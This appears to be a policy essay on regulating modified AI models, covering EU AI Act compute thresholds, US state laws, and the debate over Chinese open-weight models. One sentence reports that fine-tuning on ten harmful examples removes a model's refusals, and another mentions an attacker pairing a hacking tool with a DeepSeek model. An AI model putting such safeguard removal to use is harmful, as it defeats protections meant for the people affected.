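By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training a base model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Thomson Reuters, which has one of the largest private legal archives, used 200 billion tokens for continued pre-training. With this base model, that would take 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.3% as much as the original training. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, a modifier using next-word training would have to add a third as many tokens as the base model was trained on, here 5 trillion, to reach a third of the original compute.

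A modifier who doesn't know the original compute, and can't estimate it, uses a different threshold. If the base model counts as a systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵. Otherwise it is a third of 10²³, the level at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The difference can be enormous:

| Test for the example model | Compute needed | Extra training tokens needed |
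|---|---|---|
| A third of the original compute | 9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 trillion |
| Fallback for an ordinary base model | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 185 billion |

The same 200-billion-token job falls far below the first threshold and just above the second. A publisher that keeps its training details secret could therefore leave its customers with more legal duties. But a modifier can often make a rough estimate from the model's size and likely training data, so the second threshold should seldom apply.

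Thomson shows how much the counting method can matter. Chen and colleagues' estimate of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP is about 14 times the lower fallback threshold, but it would exceed a third of the base model's compute only if Alibaba trained that model on fewer than about 13.5 trillion tokens, which is unlikely for a leading model. Their estimate is also probably too high, and counting from parameters and tokens would put the continued pre-training below both thresholds.

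Tenet is a clearer case. Harvey's main training run made about 10,000 attempts. It would have taken about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP even if each attempt used a million tokens and all of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters were active for every token. That is 3% of Epoch AI's estimate for the smaller Kimi K2.5. Harvey therefore almost certainly isn't the provider of a new general-purpose model. Most of the model-level duties stay with Moonshot, and a European law firm has to rely on documentation that originates with Moonshot in Beijing.

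Under the Commission's other rules, publishers of free and open-source models can skip some of the documentation, but they lose this exemption if their licence requires separate commercial terms for particular uses, as the Kimi K3 licence does. If a publisher clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product sold there becomes the provider of the whole model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through somebody else's service, who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights.

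A modifier that crosses the threshold has fairly light duties. It must document only its own changes and the data it added. If the base model counts as a systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the new model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

The compute test is a poor guide to danger. The European Commission argues that the original provider can't foresee how a very large modification will change a model's risks. The same is true when fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removes the model's refusals. Compute is officially only an indicator, so the Commission could treat a small but dangerous change as significant. But its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and gives the one-third threshold as the relevant case. Biological design models mostly fall outside the rules as well. A model that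 predicts protein behaviour generates neither language nor images, and the guidelines give weather models as an example of an out-of-scope system of this kind.

The Commission published these guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect. It gained the power to fine on 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has so far relied on technical talks with companies and will use its formal powers where talks fail. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the compute thresholds could change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the thresholds among the Commission's plans for the year.

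### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. The natural reading is that someone who fine-tunes another developer's model doesn't count the compute that developer used, even if the base model was over the threshold.

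The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company has to meet both the revenue and compute thresholds. Thomson Reuters earns several billion dollars a year but, even by its own high estimate, used less than a two-hundredth of the threshold compute. Harvey meets neither threshold, with revenue of about $350 million and, on the generous estimate above, a six-hundredth of the compute. Even if Harvey's revenue doubled next year, SB 53 wouldn't cover Tenet, because its compute would still be too low.

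SB 53 may not apply to Moonshot either. To reach the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Kimi K3 would have needed about 17 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. It is therefore quite possible that the law applies to nobody involved in making Tenet.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also uses a $500 million revenue test for its main duties, which include reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Legislators wrote all three laws with the frontier labs in mind. The laws will rarely cover a specialised builder that adapts somebody else's model, however capable the adapted model is.

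### Washington's argument over Chinese models

In 2026 American officials considered acting against the base models themselves. By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). After the White House in July accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reports.

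Industry responded quickly. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies published a letter opposing broad restrictions on open-weight models, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (Miller, 2026). *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) noted that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, which does, later added its name, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*. About 230 other companies and organisations backed the letter too. Many of the backers had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, wherever its weights come from.

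As of mid-October, the US government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models from commercial use nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Congress was working on narrower measures. One bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them.

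A section of the Senate's defence bill goes furthest in restricting modified models. It would bar the Defense Department from using models linked to ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, or "derivative models" substantially derived from those models by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. If it became law, the department could use neither Tenet nor Thomson. A buyer could identify these two because their makers name the base models. A model with American weights that had been trained on a Chinese model's outputs would be far harder to identify.

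In the House committees' investigation, too, spending figures would not have revealed the use of Chinese models, because neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on American servers to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of the models, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

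*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a 20 November report in which the committee chairmen cautioned American firms against using Chinese open-weight models. Their recommendations include building American alternatives and finding out which models are in use. They compare the problem to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that keeps its tests and training data can change base models much faster than a rural carrier can replace its towers. Harvey, for example, adapted four American models in November. The committees also found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete on price and performance. That finding is too sweeping, at least for legal work, where Meta's Muse Spark Open completed nearly twice as many tasks as Kimi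 K3 in Vals AI's October test.

### Where to put the controls

One argument for focusing on the makers of base models is that there are few of them. A regulator would have to supervise perhaps a dozen companies instead of everyone who can rent a chip, and only those companies can filter hazardous material out of pre-training data. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* supports a moderate version of this approach. It calls banning open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

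But many of the most important publishers are Chinese, and American or European rules can affect them only through access to chips and markets. The number of potential makers will also grow as training gets cheaper. For biological models, which are much cheaper to train, that number may already be too large for the approach to work. The approach looks much more promising for large language models, where even Harvey and Thomson Reuters still need someone else's base model.

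Rules for risky uses avoid having to judge a model before anyone knows what it will be used for. The insurer's date-extraction tool and its recruitment tool might share the same weights, but only the recruitment tool can unfairly deny somebody a job. Regulating the use puts the burden on the company that chose it and leaves harmless adaptation alone. But such rules only work on users who can be found and who care about the law. They would not have deterred the attacker who breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Public reports cited by the House committees say the attacker used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

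Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes giving more responsibility to the firms that provide access to models, while keeping open models legal and dropping export controls that don't work. These firms could cut off a suspicious customer, but they can't see someone running a downloaded model on a private machine, which is how a careful attacker would work.

Limiting the release of weights is the only measure that deals with this attacker directly. A release can't be undone, whereas an unnecessary delay only keeps people from using the model for some months. If an open model can soon match the hacking ability of one that a frontier lab withheld, even a short delay could give software companies time to fix the flaws it would find. The limit could be temporary, with the publisher waiting for outside worst-case tests and releasing the model once defenders had caught up.

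The usual objection is that other countries would keep publishing their models. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. This is persuasive against a purely American limit, but it would be much weaker if Beijing also began to hold back its best models. Much therefore depends on whether the two governments would restrain their publishers at the same time.

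Supporters of open access worry more about a few companies or governments controlling everyone's AI. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. The government's June order to Anthropic is good evidence for their case, since it led to customers all over the world losing two models at once. An order like that could not have cut off a hospital running downloaded weights.

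Dean Ball argues that open weights discourage investment in frontier models, and that if open-weight models came to dominate, the state would end up supplying AI as public infrastructure. In a rebuttal, Truth on the Market argues that this misunderstands how markets create value. So far frontier labs have kept spending heavily despite free competitors a few months behind them, which counts against the first part of Ball's claim, although nobody knows how much they would have spent without that competition.

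A more practical weakness of open access is that users don't control future releases. A hospital that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it for as long as it likes, but Moonshot and its few competitors decide whether to release a better model and on what licence terms.
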